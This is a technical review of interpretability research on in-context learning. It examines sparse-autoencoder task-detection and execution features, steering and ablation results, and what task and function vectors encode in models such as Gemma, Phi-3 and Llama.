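Finding task-detection features required a different prompt, because a zero-shot prompt contains no output token before the answer. They averaged activations over output tokens to get a vector, put the dummy example "X → Y" before the query, and added the vector at "Y". The loss still measured how well the model answered the query. They found that layers 10 and 11 worked best and chose layer 11 because it comes just before the layer where they had studied execution features.

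Cleaning made more difference here than it had for execution features. In the 2024 post, Kharlapenko and colleagues report that vectors collected on output tokens usually did not work, while the cleaned versions often did. Cleaning therefore often created a new effect at "Y", rather than preserving an existing one as it had at the arrows, so the optimisation may have changed the answer in a way that the model doesn't normally use.

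The post warns about a problem of this kind, an "interpretability illusion" that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They looked at directions found by optimising for an effect on a model's output. Such a direction can be a mixture of two unrelated ones:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The disconnected direction varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction can change the output but doesn't normally vary with the concept. Together they behave like a representation of the concept that the model uses, although neither direction is one by itself.

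By analogy, a cleaned task vector might contain recognisable task features that have little effect and unrelated features that lower the loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggested testing for this by selecting the interpretable features, tuning only their weights and checking whether the loss still falls.

The problem may be limited. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream, where cleaning operates, are less prone to the illusion. In Phi-3, Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned a task vector at layer 4, where task vectors normally have little effect, and found that the resulting activations at layer 18 shared many features with an ordinary layer-18 task vector. This suggests that the cleaned vector worked through the model's own mechanism. The circuit search also gives detectors some independent support, because it ranks features by the effect of removing activations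 that already occur in the prompt, and a dormant direction has no such activation to remove.

### Where the features fire

For each feature, Kharlapenko and colleagues added up its activation on each type of token in a batch of few-shot prompts. They then averaged the shares across tasks:

| Token type | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output | 6.46% | 96.76% |
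| Input | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Newline | 0.54% | 0.01% |
| Instruction | 0.00% | 0.0% |

The methods produced part of this pattern, so the figures are weaker evidence for two separate roles than they appear. Cleaning for execution features started from averages over arrows and favored features that helped when added at an arrow. Features that never fire on arrows were unlikely to be in the starting set. Cleaning for detection features did the same with output tokens. The definitions also contribute, because they refer to where in an example a feature fires.

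The selection does not explain why the features are so inactive elsewhere. A feature that was equally active on inputs, arrows, outputs and newlines, with about a quarter of its activation on each, could have entered either set, and the cleaned vectors did retain some features that fire on much of the text. The zero in the arrow row is therefore informative, because the selection did not require it. If a detector recorded "this is the antonym task" as a lasting state, it could easily have stayed active through the next input and arrow. Detectors instead activate as each example is completed and then switch off, which fits the output-class and relation readings. It also fits a task-state reading in which the model stores the information at the output tokens and retrieves it when needed.

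### Steering with single features

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested each execution feature separately by adding its direction at the arrow of zero-shot prompts, with the same strength for every feature. They compared the loss with and without steering for every pair of feature and task. In the heatmap of results, most features improved exactly one task. The heatmap for detectors, which they added at "Y", showed a similar pattern.

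Both heatmaps show processed results. The researchers first treated any feature that raised the loss as having no effect. They then rescaled the results within each task so that the best feature scored 1 and the worst 0. They set scores below 0.2 to zero, then left out features with little effect on any task.

Suppose three features are tested on the same task. The first cuts the loss by half, the second cuts it by 5%, and the third triples it, so the improvements are 0.5, 0.05 and −2. Clipping changes these to 0.5, 0.05 and 0, rescaling changes them to 1, 0.1 and 0, and the threshold changes them to 1, 0 and 0. The heatmap would show one helpful feature and two that do nothing. A task's best feature would score 1 even if it cut the loss by only 2%.

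The processing therefore hides both how large the effects are and how much harm the wrong features do. In the 2024 post, some features increased the loss several-fold on tasks they did not belong to. Such harm is compatible with a feature being task-specific, since a feature that makes the model translate should make it worse at naming capitals. The threshold is a bigger concern for the claim that features rarely help with other tasks, because it removes small benefits. Kharlapenko and colleagues also published an unprocessed heatmap for execution features, which they describe as showing a few features in each task vector that improve the task, with weaker and less specific effects from the rest.

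The researchers also subtracted execution features at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples and measured the drop in accuracy. Subtracting some features lowered accuracy on the expected tasks, but the effects were much less task-specific than those of adding features. Subtracting features unrelated to any particular task lowered accuracy substantially too.

The low specificity may be due to the strength of the intervention. For each feature, Kharlapenko and colleagues chose a strength between 1 and 30 that reduced accuracy by at least 0.1 on at least one task. A feature that had no effect at low strength would get a higher one, at which almost any direction might disrupt the model. Subtracting a direction also differs from ablation, which sets a feature's activation to 0. If the activation is 3, subtracting 20 times the feature's direction leaves it at −17, a value that no SAE feature takes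 in normal use. The low specificity is therefore weak evidence against the features having specific roles. It still shows that the heatmaps for adding features don't establish that the model depends on them, and Kharlapenko and colleagues concluded that steering alone may not be enough to analyse in-context learning.

### Removing features

The ablations test that dependence more directly. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the nodes with the largest indirect effects until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured how much faithfulness fell on every other task. Removing a task's nodes mostly harmed only that task, except among closely related tasks, such as different translation tasks.

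In a later study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also found feature circuits to be task-specific, but less sharply so. They used Gemma 2 2B and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. On average, the model lost 28.3% more of its original accuracy on a task when that task's own feature circuit was removed than when another task's was. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons the gap was 29.7%, so SAE features had no advantage in specificity. The circuits were also not fully separate, since removing a different task's circuit still reduced accuracy by 26 to 31% in the four tasks where the features mattered.

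Li and Subramani also tested a task in which the model has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. When they removed 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. They concluded that these shared features encode the template of the sentence, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues' averaging and pooling would also favour template features. But their 23 tasks all use the same arrow format, so removing features for that format should have damaged every task. Most of the damage stayed within one task, so such features can't have been a large part of what they removed.

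The remaining experiment tested the connection between the two types of feature. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues selected the detector and the execution feature that were strongest when judged by steering. They then ablated the detector and measured how much the execution feature's activation fell. They held the attention patterns fixed, so the ablation could change only the information the attention heads passed on, not which tokens they attended to. For most tasks, the matching execution feature became substantially less active. Translation tasks affected one another, which suggests that they share parts of the mechanism.

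The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For professions, the strongest detector was a feature for journalists. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that the detectors for some tasks were split between several such narrow features, and attribute this to the limits of their SAEs. A plausible explanation for the weak link is that ablating the feature for one profession left the others in place, so the execution feature could remain active. They offer no explanation for the verb task and suggest investigating both further. Holding attention patterns fixed might also have hidden part of the link, if detectors influence where attention heads attend.

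The ablation does not show what information the detectors pass on. Bakalova and colleagues tested the corresponding path in Gemma 2 2B by changing the information that reached the final arrow from the example outputs. The model could still do the task when they substituted activations from other valid examples of the same task, so the path does not depend on particular entities. When they used arbitrary inputs or outputs instead, performance largely collapsed. The information passed on therefore seems to depend on the inputs as well as the outputs, whereas a signal for the output class alone would not depend on the inputs. But the test covers everything that attention heads read at the output tokens, and a single detector may carry only the information about the kind of answer.

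### Tasks that share inputs or answers

Because the steering and ablation effects are mostly task-specific, these features are unlikely to be reacting to the arrow or the layout. It is harder to tell whether they respond to single entities, because averaging over prompts, pooling over examples and skipping the early layers all made single-entity features less likely to appear. The absence of such features for most tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use them, and the journalist feature shows that narrow features can still appear despite these steps.

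Separating the output-class reading from the relation reading requires tasks with the same kind of answer. Two of the 23 tasks ask for a language, either the one a person speaks or the one spoken in a place. Ablating the circuit for one of these tasks damaged performance on the other. We would expect this overlap from features for "a language" but not from features for the relation between a person and a language. However, the ablation removed detection and execution features together, so the overlap may come from a shared mechanism for producing language names rather than from detection.

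Other features help with tasks that have different kinds of answers. In the 2024 post, Kharlapenko and colleagues describe an execution feature that helped with several tasks asking for different properties of a person. They also found that tasks translating from English shared an execution feature for translating into a foreign language. These tasks also used features that fire on foreign text, which they believe encode the target language. If so, the model represents "translate into Spanish" with at least two features, neither of which encodes the whole task.

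The three array tasks could give the clearest evidence, because they have the same inputs and the same kind of answer, and differ only in which position the answer comes from. Kharlapenko and colleagues do not discuss them separately. If a detector for "first element" improved that task but not "last element", the output-class reading would be wrong for that detector, because any element of the array can be the answer in either task.

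## What individual task features respond to

Steering and ablation measure a feature's effect on the model's answers. The passages on which a feature fires show more directly, though more roughly, what it responds to. Kharlapenko and colleagues published such passages for six detectors and six executors in Gemma 1 2B. They ran the model on text from FineWeb and sampled passages from activation ranges 0.5 wide for each feature, so the passages don't all come from the strongest activations.

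The table lists one passage for each feature and the feature's number in its SAE's dictionary. In the first row, the detector fires on "Lower" and the executor fires on "and".

| Task | Detector | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 11050: "Upper Zone and 75 Bottles in Lower Zone" | 11618: "both local and remote event logging" |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 8446: "by sending our help desk an email" | 15554: "traveling and visiting exotic locations" |
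| Person to profession | 26436: "a technology journalist and consultant" | 13458: "Faruq Hassan, Poet and critic" |
| Countries and other places | 11459: "the homeland of ties — Croatia" | 850: "all the way from Oslo Norway" |
| Foreign phrase to English | 31123: "Tres Fronteras (Three Borders)" | 5579: "joie de vivre (joy of life)" |
| English to a foreign language | 7928: "Directed By Tom Grundy Es gibt noch keine Kommentare" | 26987: "Judgment Staff (裁きの杖" |

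### Detectors

The antonym detector, 11050, is the best candidate for a feature that responds to a relation. Its ten passages all seem to complete a contrast, such as soluble and insoluble fibre, morning and evening services, or defensive and offensive positions. The output-class reading hardly applies, because opposites don't form a class of their own. The closest class would be words that come in pairs, like "upper" and "lower", but a feature for those should fire on the first half of a contrast as often as on the second.

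However, this relation is looser than the one in the task, because "morning" and "evening" contrast without being strict opposites. Seeing it also takes some guesswork, because six of the ten excerpts start too late to include the first half of the contrast. Kharlapenko and colleagues assume, for instance, that a passage containing "Long Term Target" began with "Short Term Target".

Six of the passages also repeat a noun, as in "Upper Zone" and "Lower Zone", so the feature might respond to the parallel wording. To see whether the repetition or the contrast matters more, one could compare the feature's activation on "Kitchen Zone and Garden Zone", which repeats a noun without a contrast, with its activation on "tall trees and short grass", which has a contrast but no repeated noun.

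Feature 31123, the detector for translation into English, also seems to depend on the preceding text. It fires on English glosses of Italian, Arabic, German and Spanish phrases, so it isn't tied to one source language. But at least four of its passages come from a single news sentence about the group "Tawhid wal Jihad (Monotheism and Holy War)", so the evidence is weaker than the number of passages suggests. The glosses are also in brackets, so the feature could equally well be detecting any bracketed English after a foreign phrase. A wrong gloss, such as "Tres Fronteras (Holy War)", would distinguish the two explanations, because only a translation feature should fire less on it than on a correct one.

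For translation in the other direction, from English, the passages that activate the feature are evidence against the relation reading. Feature 7928 fires where text switches from English to Spanish, German, Indonesian, French or Dutch. In the table's German example, "Directed By Tom Grundy" is followed by the German for "There are no comments yet", which is not a translation of it. Kharlapenko and colleagues call the feature a language-switch detector. In a prompt such as "dog → chien", the answer is both a switch and a translation, so the feature would fire, but it should also fire on "dog → maison", where the French word means "house". The feature depends on context, because a French word in the middle of a French page is not a switch. However, it responds to the language of the preceding text, not the meaning of the word to translate.

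The country detector, 11459, fits the output-class reading. In four of its eight passages, no place precedes the country. One of these is the phrase "More of a Switzerland", apparently a figure of speech, and another is the web address bulgariaSki.com. Three other passages connect a country to a city: "Budapest" comes shortly before "Hungary", a pun on Dublin before "Ireland", and a news dateline ending in "IA", presumably Sofia, before "Bulgaria". The last passage gives "Germany" as the meaning of "Deutschland". So the feature doesn't need a preceding place to fire, but a matching place might still make it fire more strongly, and we can't tell without the activation on each passage.

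The class may also be narrower than "countries", since all eight passages name a European country. If half the country names in web text were European, eight independent draws would all be European only about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). The passages are not independent draws, because similar names may have similar activations and Bulgaria appears twice, so this is only suggestive. Running the feature on Japan, Peru and Kenya would quickly show whether it also responds to countries outside Europe.

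It is harder to tell what feature 8446, the detector for "-ing" forms, represents. None of its ten passages gives the plain verb first, as the task does in "send → sending", so the feature doesn't seem to encode the relation between the two forms. In all ten, "by" comes just before the "-ing" form, as in "by giving", "by following" and "by animating". The feature could represent "-ing" forms in general or the use of "by" to introduce a method, but few-shot prompts for this task don't contain "by". Steering doesn't settle the question, because it activates the feature artificially and doesn't show whether the feature would have fired on "sending" after an arrow. A direct test would compare the feature's activation on "-ing" forms in the prompts with its activation on "by sending" and "she was sending".

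### One profession standing in for all of them

The strongest detector for the profession task, feature 26436, responds to a single profession. The passages it fires on contain "journalist", "journalists" and "journalism". This roughly fits the entity reading, with a concept in place of a named entity. The feature doesn't seem to require a person with a profession, since it also fires on "independent Adventist journalism".

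Kharlapenko and colleagues found no single feature that covered the task before the execution features became active. They attribute the splitting of tasks like this one among token-level features to their SAEs' limited expressivity. On this account, the model represents "a profession" at the output token, but the SAE has no feature for it.

That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out that the model also lacks a unified signal for professions at that point. The execution features could respond to any of several separate profession signals. The same SAEs learned one detector for capital cities and another for countries, or at least European ones, so they can represent some classes with a single feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that some tasks have clearer features than others, but did not investigate whether this depends on how common a task is in the model's training data.

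It may seem odd that adding a journalist feature helps the model name the professions of singers and politicians. A simple arrangement of directions would explain it. Suppose the direction of every profession feature is

d = 0.8 s + 0.6 u

where s is a direction that all professions share and u is one that belongs to a single profession, with s and u perpendicular and each of length 1. Adding the journalist feature at a strength of 10 then adds 8 units of s, exactly as adding a singer feature would. If later layers use mainly s to recognise the task, any of these features can steer the model towards it, although none of them represents professions as such. The SAE could have learned this because one specific feature is cheaper than a general feature plus a correction, as in the "Paris" example with a high sparsity penalty.

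If this account is right, the directions of different profession features should share a large component, and removing that component from the activations should weaken the profession executor more than ablating the journalist feature does. If the directions share little, the steering effect must come from something else, such as the model treating "X → journalist" as an example and inferring the task from that one word.

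In either case, the label "profession detector" would be misleading, because it implies that the feature fires on "singer" and "lawyer", and nothing in the passages suggests that it does. "Journalist" better describes what the feature detects, but a reader couldn't infer the steering effect from it.

### Executors

Unlike its detector, the profession executor, 13458, fires after people's names when a description of the person is about to follow. The descriptions range from "President" and "research fellow" to "Poet and critic", and include "MD" and "PHD", which are degrees, not occupations. The feature also helped with other tasks about people, so Kharlapenko and colleagues suggested that it may have a broader use than recalling professions. Their tasks include naming a person's language and a footballer's position. "A description of this person comes next" fits both the passages and the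 steering results better than "occupation" does. On that reading, something else must determine which property the model gives.

The same is true of 26987, the executor for translating from English into a foreign language. In some of its passages an English name is about to receive its original form in Japanese, Hebrew or Spanish. Others are plain Danish or Dutch text in which nobody is translating anything. The broadest description that fits is "foreign text comes next". Tasks that translate from English into Italian, French or Spanish share this feature, so it can't be what selects the language. (The 2025 paper describes the sharing tasks as translation to English, apparently by mistake, since the 2024 post has them translating from English.)

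Kharlapenko and colleagues think features that fire on any foreign text encode the target language. But a feature that fired equally on all foreign text could not make the model choose French over Italian, so either these features have preferences among languages or the choice depends on something else. One feature from the English-to-French vector in Phi-3 Mini fired on a French passage about copper and vanadium, which fits a preference for French but hardly establishes one. Checking which features appear in the French vector but not in the Italian or Spanish ones would be more informative. Hoang and colleagues similarly treat translation as a hybrid, because the prompt sets the direction while the words come from what the model learned in training.

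Feature 5579 fires before translations into English, including glosses in several formats. The gloss follows an opening bracket after "joie de vivre", the word "or" after "jihad", and a dash after a Sanskrit term, so the feature is unlikely to be reacting to brackets. In two passages, "karma (good and bad)" and "Nusuk (before the prayer)", the words in brackets are not a translation. The model has no access to the text after the opening bracket, and a translation was a reasonable prediction at that point, so these passages are what we would expect from a feature for "an English meaning is due here". An executor's passages therefore have to be judged by what the preceding text leads one to expect, not by what follows.

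Some executors encode an even simpler property of the next word. Feature 850 fires before place names, both cities ("in Boston") and countries ("Li Na of China"), so it is broader than the country detector. Feature 15554 fires before "-ing" forms, mostly when they follow another "-ing" form and a conjunction, as in "traveling and visiting". The past-tense feature, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call "predict past simple next", is another example.

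In a few-shot prompt this may be enough, because at the arrow in "walk →" the query supplies the verb and the feature supplies the tense. In ordinary text, however, 15554 and its detector fire in different contexts. One fires mostly after an earlier "-ing" form, and the other fires after "by". If the two features also respond to different things in prompts, that could partly explain why ablating the detector had so little effect on the executor for this task.

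The antonym executor, feature 11618, has to encode more than a type of word. It fires on "and" in phrases such as "lower and upper", "northern and southern" and "tropical and temperate". It seems to represent that a contrasting word is coming, since at "and" the model has seen only the first half of the contrast. Six of its seven passages contain "both" or "between", which often introduce contrasts, so the phrase pattern may explain some of its activity. Testing it on "both cats and dogs" and "between Monday and Friday" would show how much. The feature also improves the antonym task when added at an arrow, where neither "both" nor "between" is present, so its effect at least doesn't depend on that pattern.

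The capital feature in Gemma 2 2B, 16315, may detect that a city name comes next, whether or not the city is a national capital. Kharlapenko and colleagues took the passages that activate it from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Two of them mention national capitals, in "the capital Kabul" and "the capital, Bujumbura". But another refers to the "regional capital Poznań", and another to "downtown Greeneville", a town in Tennessee. A city name comes next in all four passages, and the word "capital" often signals one.

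For most countries, a feature meaning "name the main city" would produce the same answer as one meaning "name the capital". Australia, Turkey and Brazil would distinguish the two, because their capitals are not their largest cities. If steering with 16315 made the model more likely to answer "Sydney" than "Canberra", the label "capital prediction" would be too narrow. The word "capital" also has a financial sense. Neuronpedia lists two automatically written labels for a different feature, in the larger Gemma 2 9B. One refers to capital in the financial sense and the other to the word "capital" in geographical contexts. The passages for 16315 are all geographical, but they don't rule out that it also activates on "venture capital".

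### Why detectors vary and executors look broad

The detectors respond to anything from a single concept (journalism) or a class (countries) to something like a relation (contrasts). The executors are more alike. Most encode the kind of answer expected next, and several cover more than one task.

Part of this difference probably comes from where the features fire. At an output token, the model has just read a particular word, and the SAE has to reconstruct activations that contain a lot of information about that word, so features for single words are useful. At an arrow, the answer has not appeared yet, so a feature can be specific to one answer only if the model has already worked it out. The executors come from layer 12 of 18, and *Probe Prompting* suggests that features promoting one answer appear mainly in late layers. We would therefore expect features at the arrow to look broader than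 features at the output, whatever role either plays in recognising tasks.

What a detector responds to seems to depend on its task. Countries, professions and "-ing" forms are natural classes, and the detectors for those tasks respond to all or part of the class. Opposites don't form a class, and although English words do, a feature for them would be a poor indicator of translation in mostly English text. The detectors for opposites and translation seem to depend on an earlier word or phrase. If this pattern holds, a detector depends on the relation between input and answer only as much as its task requires, and the layer 11 capital detector belongs with the country detector. Six features are too few to establish this rule, but it predicts that detectors for a task whose answers form a class, such as naming a country's currency, should fire on members of the class with or without a matching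 input.

All of this rests on where the features fire. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such passages don't specify what changes in the model's computation when a feature is active. They read features from the model's weights instead. For a feature with encoder weights w and direction d, they score every token t in the vocabulary twice:

recognition(t) = w · e(t)

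prediction(t) = d · u(t)

Here e(t) is the model's input vector for t, and u(t) is the vector it uses to predict t. The second product uses the normalised d. High recognition scores indicate words that tend to switch the feature on, and high prediction scores indicate words that it makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise a coherent set of words were common in early layers and rare after the first third of the layers. Features that predict a coherent set became more common with depth and made up over half of the features in the last layer.

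This resembles the division between detectors and executors, but the method would be less useful on the features in the table. The Gemma models use the same vectors for input and output, so e(t) and u(t) are identical, and the two lists differ only as much as w and d do. In Gemma 2, where w and d are closely aligned, Liu and Deng got similar results from both scores, with the fewest coherent features in the middle layers. The same may be true of the Gemma 1 SAEs, because Kharlapenko and colleagues began training them with matching encoder and decoder weights.

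Liu and Deng also measured how strongly each feature's direction feeds into the next layer's attention heads, and found that this peaks in the middle of the model. A feature active on an output token can make later positions attend more to that token. Detectors could plausibly have this effect, because the model has to collect information from earlier answers at the next arrow. Neither a passage nor a list of words would reveal it. Scoring the layer-11 detectors in this way would show whether they attract attention from the heads in layer 12, and the passages could then show when that happens.

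### What web text leaves out

Web pages contain few lists in which someone repeats a small task. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that how easy a feature is to interpret depends on how much similar context the training data contains and on the size of the SAE. The passages are therefore better evidence for some conclusions than for others.

Suppose a capital detector has an activation of 6 on a capital city, and 10 if the city completes a correct country-capital pair in a list. If a text sample mentions capitals 5,000 times, and one mention in 10,000 completes such a pair, there is about a 61% chance that the sample contains no pairs. In that case, sampling passages from every range of activation wouldn't help, because the range around 10 would be empty. A reader would see only capitals in ordinary prose and conclude that the feature ignores countries, even though a matching country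 raises its activation by two thirds.

Passages like these can show that a feature doesn't require a particular input. Feature 11459 activates on Croatia in a passage without a city, so it doesn't need one. Finding out whether a matching city affects the feature's activation would take a comparison between texts with and without it. The past-tense feature would need the same comparison to find out whether present-past pairs affect it.

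The passages found to activate a feature can depend on the text collection used. For Phi-3 Mini, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic instruction data, which includes questions and answers about language. A feature from the task of naming a place's language fired on a statement that a quoted sentence "is in Finnish", and one from the profession task fired on "Laura Johnson: A science journalist". Both passages contain an input and a matching answer, like the lines of a few-shot prompt. The Gemma 2 passages come from another source. For a feature in an SAE of the same layer and size as 16315's, Neuronpedia lists the dashboard text as 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. That is about 4.7 million tokens, so a rare kind of context may not appear at all.

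A feature could also behave differently in a prompt than in ordinary text. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite evidence that language models reorganise their representations of familiar objects to fit a new task in the prompt, and expect that on such tasks the executors may become less tied to the passages that seem to define them. In the 2024 post they propose training SAEs on many more variations of in-context tasks, to separate features that matter for only one task. Those SAEs might contain a feature for correct country-capital pairs that an SAE trained on web text would be unlikely to learn. Finding one would show that the model represents the relation and that the first SAE had missed it, though the existing capital detector would still respond to the same things as before.

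## What task vectors represent: the mapping, the kind of answer or the prompt format

Kharlapenko and colleagues found many of their features by decomposing task vectors, and a decomposition can find only what the vector contains. If the vector for naming capitals carries only the information that a city name comes next, no method can extract a feature that links countries to their capitals from it. There is evidence that task vectors carry the mapping from inputs to answers, the kind of answer, and the format of the prompt, and one vector could carry all three.

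### The mapping from inputs to answers

Hendel and colleagues proposed that in-context learning has two steps. If S is the set of examples and x is the query, then

model output = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The early layers (A) compress the examples into the task vector θ, and the later layers (f) apply θ to the query without using the examples directly. On this view, θ represents the rule that the examples demonstrate.

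The main evidence is that the model keeps most of its accuracy on new queries when the task vector θ replaces the examples. Vectors taken from different examples of the same task were also closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

For capitals, transfer is weak evidence that the vector represents a mapping, because a vector that meant only "name a capital" would transfer just as well. Tasks with the same inputs and the same kind of answer are more informative, and Hendel and colleagues' detailed results include some. In one task, the model sees a short list of letters and has to give the last one. With no examples, LLaMA 7B gave the last letter 3% of the time, and in the matching task it gave the first letter 87% of the time. With the vector for "last", it gave the last letter every time. The answers to both tasks are letters from the list, so the vector must carry some information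 about position. The vector for "next letter of the alphabet" raised accuracy from 3% to 94%. The vector for "previous letter" raised it only from 4% to 52%, but prompting with examples reached only 53%.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result for two abstract rules, ABA (the third item repeats the first) and ABB (the third item repeats the second). Adding a rule's function vector to prompts without examples raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy to 0.5%.

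The vector does not carry out the rule by itself. When the researchers also switched off nine attention heads that act after the vector, accuracy fell to 13% and 29%. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors have little effect when added in late layers, and concluded that they trigger computations in the layers that follow. A vector can therefore "encode the mapping" in the sense that it selects a procedure already in the model's weights.

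Some tasks that a model can do from examples don't seem to fit into a single vector extracted from those examples. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave two models sentences such as "I do not call customer service often" and asked them either to pick out the negating word or to mark the part of the sentence that it negates. Among the sentences that the model got right with ten examples, vectors produced the right answer for about 80 to 90% on the first task but only 0 to 50% on the second. The result also depended on whether the model had to copy out the negated part, put brackets around it or give its last word.

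### The kind of answer

Passing an intermediate vector directly through the model's final layer shows which words it promotes. When Hendel and colleagues did this with the country-to-capital vector in LLaMA 13B, the top ten words included "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", as well as "capital", "cities" and "administrative". In GPT-J, all of the top 20 words for the "-ing" task were "-ing" forms.

These lists suggest that task vectors represent a kind of answer, though not always the kind in the task's name. GPT-J's list for the capital task included "Chicago", "Philadelphia" and "Germany", so "place names" describes it better than "capitals". The method can also fail. In Pythia 12B, it produced mostly single letters for the same task, although the vector worked on 58% of queries.

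Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation of why answers appear in these lists. They study transformers with linear attention, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. In their model, one half of an activation holds an example's input x and the other half holds its answer y. They show that a weighted sum of the examples can form at an arrow during training. Leaving out a constant factor for each half, it is

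z = (x̄, ȳ), where x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

This has the form of a single example with a blended input and a blended answer. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector in a real language model also acts as a single blended example.

The final layer reads the answer half of an activation, so applying it to z gives ȳ. If the examples are France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo and Peru → Lima, ȳ is a blend of three capitals, and the words nearest to it should be names of capitals. These decoded words would not reflect the input half, which could partly explain why Todd and colleagues found that decoded words do not fully identify a function vector.

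The model also predicts what such a vector cannot do. From one example (x̄, ȳ), the simplest version of the model estimates the mapping as the matrix W = ȳx̄ᵀ, again up to a constant. Its answer to a query x is then

Wx = (x̄ · x) ȳ

The query affects only the number x̄ · x, so every answer is a multiple of ȳ and the matrix has rank one.

Some tasks run in both directions, such as switching letters between lower and upper case. A rank-one matrix W can do such a task only if each pair x and y satisfies y = x, as in copying, or y = −x, which might roughly describe antonyms. The task requires Wx = y and Wy = x, and all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

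Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples, mixing tasks with their reverses in the same prompt. The table shows the accuracy of task vectors in each direction alone, then accuracy on the mixed task using either the examples or the vector. Copying and antonyms have no separate reverse.

| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Mixed, examples | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
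| Lower case ↔ upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English ↔ Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Verb ↔ "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular ↔ plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

As predicted, the vector led the model to the right letter in the mixed letter task, but not reliably to the right case.

Taken literally, though, the linear model predicts more failures than occur. A rank-one matrix cannot map 26 lowercase letters to 26 different capitals either, because all its outputs lie on one line, yet the vector for that task was right 91% of the time. Other parts of the language model must supply the particular answer, presumably its nonlinear layers and stored knowledge. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified transformers may not capture the complexity of real language models.

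A simpler hypothesis, that the vector carries only the kind of answer, also accounts for most of the table. Under this hypothesis, mixing the two directions leaves the vector with "a letter of either case", which doesn't specify upper or lower case. But the hypothesis can't explain the antonym result, because "an adjective" describes synonyms equally well, or the vectors for the first and last letters of a list. The kind of answer is therefore a large part of what many task vectors carry, but the vectors for some tasks must carry more.

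### Recognising a task and learning one

How much more a vector must encode depends on whether the model already knows the task. In 2023, Pan and colleagues distinguished task recognition from task learning by altering the labels in classification prompts. If researchers scramble the labels, the examples still show which answers are possible, but not which answer goes with which input, so any remaining accuracy must come from task recognition. If they replace "negative" with an arbitrary symbol such as "0", the model has to learn what the symbol stands for from the examples, which is task learning.

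In a study of attention heads, Yang and colleagues connect task vectors mainly to recognition. They found that recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked at about the top 20% for recognition but only at about the top 50% for learning. Without examples, the model's activation is poorly aligned with the directions of the possible answers. Yang and colleagues explain that the outputs of recognition heads make effective task vectors because they restore this alignment.

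The learning heads attend more to the query, which suggests another reason why task vectors might favour recognition. Hendel and colleagues' dummy query and the averaging over many prompts are both meant to remove information about any particular query, so a vector extracted this way can't contain what a learning head computes from the real query. A task vector may therefore be a poor record of how the model learns an unfamiliar mapping, even if it is a good record of how the model identifies a familiar one.

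### The prompt format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the vector for a task stays the same when the prompt's language or question format changes. They presented each of seven concepts, including antonyms, translation and plurals, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran these prompts on four Llama and Qwen models and built two vectors for each concept. Each vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token before the answer, but the researchers used a different method to choose the heads for each.

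For function vectors, they chose heads by their effect on the answer, much as Todd and colleagues had done. They broke the pattern in a prompt, for example by pairing "House" with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small", so that the model had little reason to answer "Clean" with "Dirty". Then they replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

effect = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer)

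They chose heads for concept vectors by comparing each head's outputs across prompts, regardless of the head's effect. For every pair of prompts, they computed the cosine similarity between the head's two outputs (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). A head scored highly if these similarities matched a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept, even in different formats, and a 0 for every other pair.

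The two methods found mostly different heads, with no more than four of the top 20 in common in any model. Function vectors grouped by format. Those for the same concept were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while those from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped by concept, with a weaker format grouping (0.55).

Function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions with a word, as in open-ended prompts, instead of a letter. The kind of answer therefore does not explain the grouping. The formats also differ in more than layout, because the model picks an answer from the text in a multiple-choice prompt but has to produce the answer itself in an open-ended one. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*,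 had already found that function-vector heads are particularly sensitive to this difference. Changing only the layout does less damage. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' function vectors still reached an average accuracy of 40.0% on 20 templates with other prefixes and separators, compared with 57.5% on the original.

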